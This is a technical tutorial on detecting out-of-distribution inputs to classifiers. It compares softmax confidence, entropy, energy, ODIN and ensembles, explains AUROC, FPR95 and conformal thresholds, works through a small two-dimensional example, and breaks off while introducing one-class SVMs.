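# Classical anomaly detectors and neural uncertainty scores for detecting out-of-distribution inputs

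## Unfamiliar inputs and how detectors are scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a trained model is unlike the model's training data. An input is familiar, or in-distribution, if it comes from the training distribution and belongs to one of the training classes. Otherwise it is unfamiliar, or OOD. For example, it may belong to an unknown class or be another kind of data altogether. The model is usually a classifier, which assigns every input to one of a fixed list of classes. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues, gives the example of a food classifier that receives a selfie. The classifier should decline to name a dish, but without an added check it names one.

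Methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs come from two traditions. Anomaly detectors, such as the one-class support vector machine and the isolation forest, model the normal data and need no classifier. Neural-network researchers instead used numbers that a classifier already produces, beginning with its confidence in its answer. Both approaches give each input a single unfamiliarity score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which the score raises an alarm. A good result can therefore depend as much on the cut-off, or on the representation of the data given to the detector, as on the detector itself.

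### Why a classifier always answers

The layers of a neural classifier turn an input, say the pixels of a photograph, into a vector of numbers called features. The final layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class. These raw class scores are the logits, and the softmax function converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_N$ of $N$ classes into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_N}}$$

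The classifier returns the class with the largest probability. It has no "none of these" option, so the probabilities of the known classes add up to 1 even when the input belongs to none of them. These probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12, and so do logits of −8 and −10, although the network's response for both classes is weak in the second case.

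Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, found that classifiers spread their probability thinly over the classes for only a small fraction of unknown inputs. They described a cut-off on softmax probability as rejecting uncertain predictions rather than unknown classes. When Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average confidence in the predicted digit was 91%.

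The geometry of a classifier partly explains why it can be confident about unfamiliar inputs. *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* (Mahdavi and Carvalho, 2021) describes a linear classifier that separates bicycles from airplanes with a flat boundary. The classifier labels everything on one side "airplane", and its confidence grows with distance from the boundary, so an unknown object far out on that side gets the label with high confidence. The usual formal measure of this problem is open space risk, which is the fraction of the volume labeled as a given class that lies far from any training example. A classifier that labels an unlimited region does badly on this measure, however accurate it is on familiar data.

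### Neighbouring tasks

Several research fields work on versions of this problem under overlapping names. Yang and colleagues sort them partly by what changes between training and use. Under semantic shift, the classes change, as when a digit classifier receives a letter. Under covariate shift, the classes stay the same but the inputs look different, as when sketches replace photographs. Most OOD detection targets semantic shift, since a good classifier should still recognise a dog in a sketch. Medical imaging is one exception, because a hospital may prefer a model that rejects anything that deviates from its training data.

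Anomaly detection starts from a definition of normal, such as undamaged products from one assembly line, and tests whether a new item departs from it. The normal data may contain several classes, but the detector need not tell them apart. Outlier detection, strictly speaking, has no training stage and looks for unusual items within a complete dataset. In open-set recognition, the system must either assign an input to the right known class or reject it as unknown. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) treats one-class detection as the extreme case of open-set recognition, with only one known class.

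OOD detection and open-set recognition are harder to separate because both usually require classifying familiar inputs well and rejecting the rest. According to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (2024), they differ mainly in how researchers build the tests. Open-set researchers split one dataset by class, for example by training on six of the ten digits in MNIST, a standard handwriting dataset, and holding back the other four as unknowns. OOD researchers train on a whole dataset, such as the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10, and take unfamiliar images from another, such as the house numbers of SVHN. Another survey, *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), instead distinguishes the two by scope, limiting open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain. The choice of test matters more than the name because images from a different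 dataset can differ in style as well as content, and a detector may score well by picking up the style.

Detecting misclassified familiar inputs is a different problem from detecting unfamiliar ones, and Hendrycks and Gimpel already treated it separately. A hypothetical classifier of apes and bears from *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) shows where the two problems differ. The answers in the table are invented.

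| Input | Classifier's answer | Unfamiliar? | Wrong answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bear | bear | no | no |
| Ape | bear | no | yes |
| Ape of a breed absent from training | ape | open to dispute | no |
| Meerkat | bear | yes | yes |
| House number | ape | yes | yes |

An ideal OOD detector raises no alarm when a classifier mistakes an ape for a bear in a familiar kind of photograph, and the standard test counts an alarm in this case as an error. Jaeger and colleagues object that most OOD papers give detecting a classifier's failures as their main purpose but then measure something else. They prefer to score a detector by the classifier's error rate on the inputs the detector lets through, averaged over all cut-offs. Their objection is strong wherever a detector is meant to protect a classifier, but it does not apply to pure anomaly detection, which has no classifier.

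The meerkat and the house number also differ in difficulty. The meerkat is near OOD, meaning that it resembles the training data, and the house number is far OOD. *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark that reimplements more than 30 methods, applies this distinction to whole datasets. Near-OOD datasets bring only new classes, while far-OOD datasets also have an obviously different style. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, two other collections of everyday objects, and the far sets include digits, textures and scenes. Such sets need to be cleaned of images that show the training classes, and the OpenOOD team removed 1,207 images from Tiny ImageNet because they showed CIFAR-10 classes.

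### Two places to look

A detector can use the classifier's output, either the logits or the softmax probabilities, and treat signs of uncertainty as signs that an input is unfamiliar. Or it can model the familiar data without using that output, then measure how badly a new input fits. The model can be built on the raw pixels of an image, the features inside a network, or the columns of a table when each input is a row of measurements. An anomaly detector can work with any of these representations and doesn't use the class labels.

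Bendale and Boult argued that distance from the training data should be measured in feature space rather than pixel space, but they noted that this can fail. An unknown kind of shark produces activations much like those of known sharks, so its distance is small and the detector still needs to check uncertainty. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue more generally that neither high uncertainty nor a large distance in feature space is the same as being unfamiliar. A blurred photograph of a bear, for example, can produce high uncertainty even though it is familiar. They argue that the resulting errors are irreducible, even with larger models, more data or a combination of the two kinds of score.

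### AUROC and FPR95

The most common summary of a detector is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar inputs caught against the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged, at every cut-off. The area under it is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a random familiar one. Suppose three familiar inputs score 1, 2 and 4, and two unfamiliar ones score 3 and 5. The unfamiliar input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

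The AUROC depends only on ranks, so a score can be badly wrong as a probability and still be useful. The digit classifier had 91% confidence on the noise images, but the AUROC was 0.90 because its confidence on most real digits was even higher. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tested a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text. The AUROC was 0.80 for words from tweets but only 0.61 for words from weblogs, which are closer to newspaper style.

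FPR95 is the false positive rate when the true positive rate is 95%, so it describes one point on the ROC curve. The usual convention treats familiar inputs as the positive class. FPR95 is then the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts when its cut-off is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. Lower is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017), *OpenOOD* and *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) all define it this way.

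Other papers use the name FPR95 for a different quantity. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) treats unfamiliar inputs as the positive class, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs falsely flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. *No True State-of-the-Art* (2021) reports the same quantity as FNR@95. *Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects* (2023) criticizes papers that cite one another but switch between the two definitions without explanation.

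The two conventions can give very different FPR95 values for the same detector. If a detector scores 90% of unfamiliar inputs above every familiar one and the remaining 10% below every familiar one, its AUROC is 0.90. A cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar inputs lets through 10% of the unfamiliar ones, so the usual FPR95 is 10%. But catching 95% of the unfamiliar inputs requires a cut-off below every familiar score, so FPR95 under the opposite convention is 100%. AUROC doesn't depend on the convention, because swapping the classes and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

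Similar published figures can measure different errors. For plain softmax confidence on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% with Tiny ImageNet as the unfamiliar data, and Hendrycks and colleagues report 34.9% averaged over several unfamiliar datasets. Liang's figure is the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar, while Hendrycks's is the share of familiar images flagged as unfamiliar.

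### Setting a threshold from familiar data

A deployed detector needs one cut-off, fixed before unfamiliar inputs arrive. Developers can set it with familiar data alone by holding back some inputs from training, computing their unfamiliarity scores, and choosing the value that 5% of those scores exceed. About 5% of new familiar inputs will then raise false alarms, provided they come from the same distribution. A cut-off based on the training examples would often be too low, because a model tends to fit those examples better than new ones.

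Conformal prediction, a statistical technique for attaching guarantees to scores, makes the procedure precise. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* (2024) treats "this input is familiar" as a hypothesis to test. With $n$ held-back familiar inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an unfamiliarity score $s$, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{1 + n}$$

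where the symbol # counts the held-back inputs that look at least as unfamiliar as $x$. If 19 of 999 do, the p-value is 20/1000, or 0.02, and a detector with a 5% false-alarm target flags the input. The formula also shows how little data is too little. With ten held-back inputs the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, about 0.09, so the detector can never raise an alarm at the 5% level; it takes at least 19.

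*Multiple Testing Framework for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) points out that the guarantee holds only on average over the held-back sets that could have been drawn. An unlucky set can give a false-alarm rate above the target for as long as the detector is in use. *Score Combining for Contrastive OOD Detection* (2025) lowers the cut-off on the p-value until the rate stays below the target with a chosen probability, say 95%, over the draw of the set. The detector then catches somewhat fewer out-of-distribution inputs.

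Setting a detector's cut-off on familiar data fixes its false alarm rate but not its miss rate. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, tested ODIN, the modified softmax score that Liang and colleagues introduced, with a single cut-off that flagged 5% of CIFAR-10 images. It missed 4.3% of Tiny ImageNet and 50.9% of SVHN, even though its AUROC on SVHN was 0.899. When they chose the cut-off using CIFAR-100 as a stand-in for unfamiliar data, the misses on SVHN fell to 17.0%, but the false alarms rose to 19.6%. They advise setting the cut-off on familiar data or on a separate unfamiliar set, then keeping it the same for every test set. Many benchmarks do neither and in effect use a new cut-off for each dataset. Liang and colleagues went further and tuned ODIN's own settings on 1,000 held-out images from each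 unfamiliar dataset.

### Accuracy and base rates

Accuracy at a fixed threshold is the share of all inputs, familiar and unfamiliar, that the detector classifies correctly. It is simple to explain but easily misread, because it depends on the proportion of unfamiliar inputs in the test.

If 1% of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar, a detector that catches 80% of the unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 5% of the familiar ones will flag 80 unfamiliar inputs and 495 familiar ones.

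| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Familiar | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms are correct, about 14%. The detector's accuracy is 94.85%, lower than the 99% that a detector would reach by never raising an alarm.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and it depends heavily on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. On a test set with equal numbers of each, 94% of the same detector's alarms would be right. With one unfamiliar input to five familiar ones, the ratio in the experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, 76% would be right. The detector's AUROC would be the same in all three settings. For half of the alarms to be right when 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.8% with no loss of detection. Some papers therefore add the area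 under the precision-recall curve (AUPR), which takes the mix into account. However, it reflects the mix in the test set, and the mix in deployment is usually unknown.

### A small worked example

Ten training points and three test points are enough to work through every detector by hand. Each point has two coordinates, which can represent two features from a neural network or two columns of a table.

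| Role | Points |
|---|---|
| Class A, training | (−2, 0), (−2, 1), (−2, −1), (−1, 0), (−3, 0) |
| Class B, training | (2, 0), (2, 1), (2, −1), (1, 0), (3, 0) |
| P, test | (2, 0.5) |
| Q, test | (10, 0) |
| R, test | (0, 0) |

Each class forms a small cross, and class B is the mirror image of class A. P is familiar because it lies inside class B, halfway between two of the class's training points. Q is clearly unfamiliar because it lies seven units past class B's outermost training point, on the side away from class A. R lies exactly between the classes. It could be a hard case of A or B, or the first member of a third class, and we can't tell which from the coordinates alone.

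## Softmax confidence, entropy and ensemble disagreement

The two crosses of the worked example lie on either side of zero along the first coordinate, $x_1$, so a classifier can separate them with that coordinate alone. Suppose training produces the classifier

$$p(B \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-4x_1}}$$

with the remaining probability going to class A. This classifier labels all ten training points correctly, each with a probability of at least 0.98. It gives class B a probability of about 0.9997 for P, practically 1 for Q and exactly 0.5 for R. A detector that uses only these numbers has no reason to flag Q, although Q lies far from every training point.

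### Softmax confidence and entropy

Softmax confidence is the largest class probability, $\max_i p_i$. Hendrycks and Gimpel used its negative as an unfamiliarity score, so the inputs with the lowest confidence rank as the most unfamiliar. In the example, R ranks as the most unfamiliar, followed by P and then Q.

Predictive entropy takes all the class probabilities into account:

$$H(p) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log p_i$$

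Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log N$, when all $N$ classes have equal shares. With natural logarithms, it is 0.693 for R (the maximum for two classes), 0.003 for P and almost zero for Q. The order is the same as before.

With two classes the order is always the same, because the larger probability determines the smaller one and entropy falls steadily as the larger one rises from 0.5 to 1. With three or more classes the two scores can disagree, since softmax confidence ignores how the rest of the probability is spread. Take these outputs from a classifier with four classes:

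| Input | Class probabilities | Softmax confidence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Second | 0.55, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 | 0.55 | 1.18 |

Softmax confidence ranks the first input as more unfamiliar, while entropy ranks the second as more unfamiliar. Entropy's ranking is arguably better here, because the first pattern is typical of a familiar object that could belong to either of two similar classes. The two scores can disagree more when there are more classes. With 1,000 classes and a confidence of 0.5, entropy can range from 0.69, if one other class has the remaining probability, to 4.15, if the other 999 share it equally.

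Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2023), in *A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet*, compared such scores on 525 existing classifiers for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They took unfamiliar images from other classes in a bigger version of ImageNet, after removing classes that overlapped with the training classes, such as "bear", which overlaps with "brown bear". For each network and score, they averaged the network's confidence on 150 images from each unfamiliar class. They used these averages to form eleven groups of 1,000 classes, from easy to hard, and tested the detector on 50 other images per class.

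Entropy beat softmax confidence in most cases. Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, an earlier version of the study with 484 networks, found that the median network did better with entropy except at levels 7, 8 and 9 on a difficulty scale from 0 to 10. The images at each level depend on the score as well as the network, so the two scores were not tested on identical images. Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, compared the scores on identical images from five small image datasets and found an average AUROC of 0.884 for entropy and 0.877 for softmax confidence. Entropy is a reasonable default, but the gain is small.

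### Maximum logit and energy

Softmax removes whatever all the logits have in common. Two other scores keep this information. The maximum logit is $\max_i z_i$, and the energy score is

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{z_i/T}$$

where $T$ is a constant called the temperature, usually 1. A low maximum logit or a high energy counts as a sign of unfamiliarity. The two scores are close relatives: *Class-wise Thresholding for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the negative energy as a smooth approximation of the maximum logit. At $T = 1$ the negative energy is never below the maximum logit and never exceeds it by more than $\log N$. For logits of 2 and 0 it is 2.13, and for −8 and −10, which give the same probabilities, it is −7.87.

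Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, derived a simple relation between energy and softmax confidence:

$$\log \max_i p_i = E(x) + \max_i z_i$$

Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high maximum logit, so the two terms partly cancel and softmax confidence loses some of the signal. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a network trained on CIFAR-10 had a softmax confidence of 1.0 on a familiar image and 0.99 on an image of a house number, while the negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11. By the same formula, the maximum logits were also about 11.2 and 7.1, so nearly all of the extra separation came from the maximum logit.

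On six unfamiliar datasets, the energy score reduced this network's average FPR95 from 51.0% to 33.0%. Average AUROC rose much less, from 0.909 to 0.919, and AUROC fell on textures and house numbers. The improvement was therefore mostly at the cut-off that accepts 95% of familiar images, and would have looked minor if only AUROC had been reported.

The argument for using the maximum logit is based on classifiers with many classes. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) point out in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* that a large classifier often divides its probability among classes that look alike. Softmax confidence is then low for a familiar image whose exact class is hard to determine, but the largest logit can still be high. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) notes that softmax keeps the order of the classes for each input but changes how different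 inputs rank relative to each other.

In their tests, the maximum logit raised the average AUROC from 0.852 to 0.872 for a network trained on ImageNet and from 0.760 to 0.858 for one trained on Places365, a collection of scene images. About half of the gain on Places365 came from artificial images of blobs, for which the AUROC rose from 0.72 to 0.98. For photographs of scene types missing from the training set, it rose only from 0.61 to 0.64. On CIFAR-10, which has ten distinct classes, the difference was only 0.001.

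Later comparisons do not support preferring the maximum logit in general. Galil and colleagues found that it made detection worse for most of their 525 networks but much better for vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. One vision transformer improved by 10.6% and, with the maximum logit, had the best detection in the study. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) favours softmax with a temperature because the maximum logit does not use the other classes' logits.

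One reason for the mixed results is that the usual training loss depends on the logits only through softmax. Adding the same number to every logit for an input changes the maximum logit and the energy but not the probabilities or the loss, so how well these scores work depends on which of the equivalent sets of logits a network learns. The example's classifier can produce the same probabilities with logits of $-2x_1$ for class A and $2x_1$ for class B, or with 0 and $4x_1$. With the first pair, the maximum logit is 4 at the centre of class A, (−2, 0), and 0 at R, so R correctly ranks as less familiar. With the second pair, the maximum logit is 0 at both points, and R has the lower energy (−0.69 against −0.0003), so energy ranks it as more familiar than the centre of class A. Liu and colleagues argue that training pushes down the energy of familiar inputs, but the loss alone can't guarantee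 this.

### Temperature scaling and ODIN

Temperature scaling divides every logit by $T$ before softmax:

$$p_i(x; T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature above 1 evens out the probabilities. ODIN, the detector from Liang and colleagues that the previous section used to illustrate thresholds, combines a temperature with a small change to the input. *Igeood* (2022) gives the formula, which simplifies to

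$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\hat{y}}(x; T)\right)$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted class and $\varepsilon$ is a small step. The detector first runs the network to get a prediction. It then computes how each pixel affects the probability of the predicted class, and moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it. Finally it runs the network on the altered image and uses the largest temperature-scaled probability as its score.

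With two classes, temperature alone can't change the order of inputs, because confidence depends only on the gap between the two logits and dividing every gap by the same number preserves their order. With more classes it can. At a high temperature, softmax confidence is approximately

$$\frac{1}{N} + \frac{\max_i z_i - \bar{z}}{NT}$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average logit. The ranking then depends on how far the largest logit stands above the average. This is close to the maximum logit score, except that adding a constant to all the logits no longer matters.

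The change to the input helps only if it raises confidence more for familiar inputs than for unfamiliar ones. In the example it cannot, because a step of 0.1 widens the gap between the logits by 0.4 for every point, so Q keeps the highest confidence. In a deep network the effect varies between inputs. Galil and colleagues found that ODIN helps many ImageNet networks and harms others.

ODIN also needs more computation than the scores described so far. In *Entropic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Macêdo, Ren and colleagues (2020) estimate that it makes each prediction at least three times slower, because it requires two runs through the network and a gradient computation between them. They also object to tuning the temperature and step size on unfamiliar samples, because the detector may then work well on that kind of input but worse on the kinds it encounters in use.

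The table collects the scores for the three test points, using the symmetric logits $-2x_1$ and $2x_1$.

| Score | Sign of unfamiliarity | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | low | 0.9997 | ≈ 1 | 0.50 |
| Entropy | high | 0.003 | ≈ 0 | 0.69 |
| Maximum logit | low | 4 | 20 | 0 |
| Energy | high | −4.00 | −20.00 | −0.69 |
| Softmax confidence at T = 10 | low | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

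Every row ranks Q as the most familiar of the three.

### Monte Carlo dropout and deep ensembles

Disagreement between networks is another possible sign that an input is unfamiliar. To build a deep ensemble, developers train several networks on the same data from different random starting weights, then average their probabilities. The networks may give different answers where the data do not determine the answer.

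Monte Carlo dropout approximates an ensemble with less compute, since it needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off random units in the network at each step. Developers normally disable it after training, but Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on and runs the same input through the network many times. Each pass uses a different set of units and can give a different answer.

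Galil and colleagues averaged the class probabilities over 30 dropout passes and took the entropy of the average. *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021) instead averages the largest probability from each pass, which can hide disagreement between passes. With two classes, if one pass gives class A a probability of 0.9 and another gives class B 0.9, the average of the largest probabilities is still 0.9. The averaged class probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5, which have the highest possible entropy. Part of dropout's benefit may come from using entropy, since Galil and colleagues found that the repeated passes improved only slightly on the entropy of a single ordinary pass.

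For an ensemble of $M$ members with outputs $p^{(1)}, \dots, p^{(M)}$ and average output $\bar{p}$, the total entropy has two parts:

$$H(\bar{p}) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H\left(p^{(m)}\right) + I$$

The first part is the average entropy of the individual members. The second, $I$, is the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member. It measures disagreement and is zero when all members give the same probabilities. Researchers often call the first part aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from ambiguity in the data, and the second epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about which model is right.

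Suppose that an ensemble for the worked example has two members, one with its boundary at $x_1 = -0.5$ and the other at $x_1 = 0.5$. Both boundaries separate the training classes perfectly. Keeping the same steepness as before gives these results:

| Point | p(B), first member | p(B), second member | Total entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.99995 | 0.9975 | 0.0097 | 0.0089 | 0.0008 |
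| Q | ≈ 1 | ≈ 1 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 |
| R | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

The members disagree about R, and almost half of its total entropy is mutual information. If both members gave R a probability of 0.5, the total would be the same but the mutual information would be zero, so splitting the entropy distinguishes disagreement between members from uncertainty they share. The split doesn't help detect Q if it belongs to a new class, because both members are nearly certain of the same wrong answer and the mutual information is even lower than for P.

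Li and colleagues object more broadly to using disagreement. As familiar data accumulate, the range of plausible models shrinks and the ensemble members increasingly agree. But unfamiliar inputs still exist, so a score that fades as the training set grows can't directly measure unfamiliarity. The researchers demonstrated this with a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, treating the final layer's weights as uncertain and keeping the features fixed. With more training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of a single network.

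The demonstration is less general than the argument. With fixed features and a linear final layer, enough familiar data determine the output for every input, even unusual ones. Networks that learn different features could agree on all familiar inputs and still disagree on unfamiliar ones. But nothing in ordinary training makes them disagree there, and Q is a case where they don't.

### Confidence far from the training data

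A simple linear classifier gives Q high confidence, and Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved a similar result for a large class of neural networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU is a unit that outputs its input when the input is positive and zero otherwise. Networks of these units are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

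The proof follows an input $x$ as a factor $\alpha$ scales it up. Since there are finitely many regions, the point $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that extends to infinity and never leaves it. From then on each logit has the form

$$z_k(\alpha x) = \alpha \, (v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where the vector $v_k$ and the constant $a_k$ belong to that region. If one class has a larger $v_k \cdot x$ than all the others, its lead over them grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The theorem holds for almost every starting direction, provided that no two classes have the same vector $v_k$ in a region. Hein and colleagues consider this condition very weak, because a normally trained network would hardly violate it.

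Temperature scaling can't fix the problem because dividing the logits by a fixed $T$ only slows their growth. ODIN's change to the input raises the confidence further. Hein and colleagues conclude that no method that uses only the classifier's output can recognise these inputs.

A radial basis function (RBF) network behaves differently because each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from the data, all the logits approach zero and the probabilities become equal. If each class's logit in the worked example is the sum of $e^{-d^2}$ over its own five training points, where $d$ is the distance to the point, class B's probability is about 0.90 for P and 0.50 for both R and Q. The output now flags Q but doesn't distinguish it from R. Hein and colleagues describe obtaining a similar guarantee for ordinary deep networks as an open problem.

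Their theorem requires inputs that can grow without limit, so it does not directly apply to images, whose pixel values have a fixed range. It is a more immediate concern for tables with unbounded columns, such as income or sensor readings, unless developers clip the values first.

### Why softmax confidence still works

Pearce and colleagues note that published AUROCs for detecting unfamiliar inputs with softmax confidence range from 0.75 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance, and that methods designed to capture uncertainty usually add only 0.01 to 0.05. They attribute this to two tendencies of trained networks.

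One explanation for why softmax confidence can detect unfamiliar inputs is the arrangement of the classes in feature space. The final layer has a weight vector for each class, and in trained networks these vectors tend to have similar lengths and evenly spread directions. With three classes, they would be 120 degrees apart. This arrangement leaves a large region of low confidence near the class boundaries, where unfamiliar inputs can fall. To test this, Pearce and colleagues trained networks on three handwritten digits, with the final weights either fixed in various arrangements or free to adjust during training. Accuracy was always around 99.5%, but detection of clothing images was good only when the weights were evenly spread or free to adjust.

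The second tendency is that deep networks filter out whatever does not help them separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image seldom contains the patterns that the filters respond to, or contains them in unusual combinations, so its features tend to be weak. The effect on confidence follows from writing a logit, without its constant term, as

$$z_i = \lVert w_i \rVert \, \lVert f \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

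where $f$ is the feature vector, $w_i$ is the weight vector of class $i$ and $\theta_i$ is the angle between them. A shorter feature vector shrinks all the logits, just as a higher temperature does, and lowers the confidence. Pearce and colleagues checked what the filter lets through by feeding a digit classifier about 100 million random black-and-white patterns. The patterns with the highest confidence all had features that resembled digits.

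On this account, two-dimensional plots misrepresent deep networks. A network with two inputs has hardly any features to extract, and the easiest way to make an outlier is to scale up a training point. Q is such an outlier, at five times the centre of class B, which is (2, 0). Image datasets have no real equivalent, because multiplying the pixel values of a digit gives a brighter image of the same digit.

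Pearce and colleagues also estimated why softmax confidence sometimes fails. They trained a network on each of five image datasets in turn and used the other four as unfamiliar data. Scoring inputs by the entropy of the output gave an average AUROC of 0.884. They then fitted a Gaussian mixture, a set of bell-shaped clusters, to the features of the familiar images and scored each input by how improbable its features were. This raised the AUROC to 0.926. They attribute the gain of 4.2 percentage points to errors that arise in the final layer, where unfamiliar inputs get high confidence or ambiguous familiar ones get low confidence. They attribute the remaining 7.4 points, the gap to a perfect AUROC of 1, to familiar and unfamiliar images producing the same features, which no score computed from those features could correct.

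These shares are estimates, and the 7.4 points may be too high because any flaw in the Gaussian mixture counts as feature overlap. But the experiment suggests that the features can limit a result more than the choice of score. With a network pretrained on ImageNet, entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.995 and the Gaussian mixture 1.000. This second test used different datasets, including satellite images, flowers and pets, so better features may not explain the whole improvement.

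All of these tests paired unrelated datasets with few ambiguous images, and Pearce and colleagues warn that softmax confidence may do worse elsewhere. Near-OOD inputs are an obvious case, because they contain many of the patterns the network has learned to detect. All 525 networks that Galil and colleagues tested labelled more than half of the viceroy butterfly images as monarchs, a training class that looks almost the same.

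### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

Point R shows another limit of output-based scores. With a probability of 0.5, it could be a borderline member of A or B, or it could belong to a third class. Classifiers learn to give low confidence where the training classes overlap, so some in-distribution inputs should have high entropy.

Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and Li and colleagues found that networks were on average much less certain about them. Output-based scores had an AUROC of only about 0.6 when separating these familiar photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a set of photographs from new classes. The scores also often missed unfamiliar images. Images of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, had the same range of uncertainty as familiar images, and detection was close to chance. Over 14 networks and several unfamiliar datasets, the average FPR95 was above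 60% for softmax confidence, entropy, maximum logit and energy, so the detectors accepted most of the unfamiliar images.

These results support their argument that uncertainty differs from unfamiliarity, because a classifier's uncertainty concerns only which of the known labels is right. A classifier that has only learned to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an airplane a dog if the airplane shares a feature that separates dogs from cats. An ideal classifier of cats and dogs does not need to learn what makes an airplane different from both.

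The scores can still be useful, and Li and colleagues themselves describe softmax confidence as highly competitive with more elaborate detectors. Their results are compatible with Pearce and colleagues' explanation that unfamiliar inputs tend to produce weak features but need not. This tendency is most useful when the familiar data contain little ambiguity and the unfamiliar data share few features with them.

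Developers can try to make uncertainty a better sign of unfamiliar data by training the classifier to be uncertain about examples of such data. Hein and colleagues did this with noise images. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure, which uses real images from other sources. Liu and colleagues trained their network to give such outliers high energy, and its average FPR95 fell from 33.0% to 3.3%. The outliers came from a very large and varied image collection, so the result shows what is possible when suitable examples are available.

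Li and colleagues found that outlier exposure improved a CIFAR-10 network's detection of most new classes but reduced its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in altered images. A network that has learned to be uncertain about many kinds of unusual image is also less able to classify a familiar object in an unusual form.

Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar weakness. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in the "other" class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do the same for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

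## One-class support vector machines

A one-class support vector machine (one-class SVM) draws a boundary around the training points and treats everything outside as unfamiliar. It needs no class labels or examples of unfamiliar data. Its score depends on where an input lies relative to the boundary, regardless of the class a network would assign to it.

Schölkopf, Williamson and colleagues (2000) proposed the one-class support vector machine in *Support Vector Method for Novelty Detection*. It looks for a small region that contains most of the data, which is easier than estimating how probable every possible input is. The user chooses roughly what share of the training points may fall outside the region. Many regions would meet this limit, so the algorithm prefers small ones, and what counts as small depends on the kernel.

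### Separating the data from the origin

A kernel $k(x, y)$ is a function that measures how similar two inputs are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x, y) = e^{-\gamma \lVert x - y \rVert^2}$$

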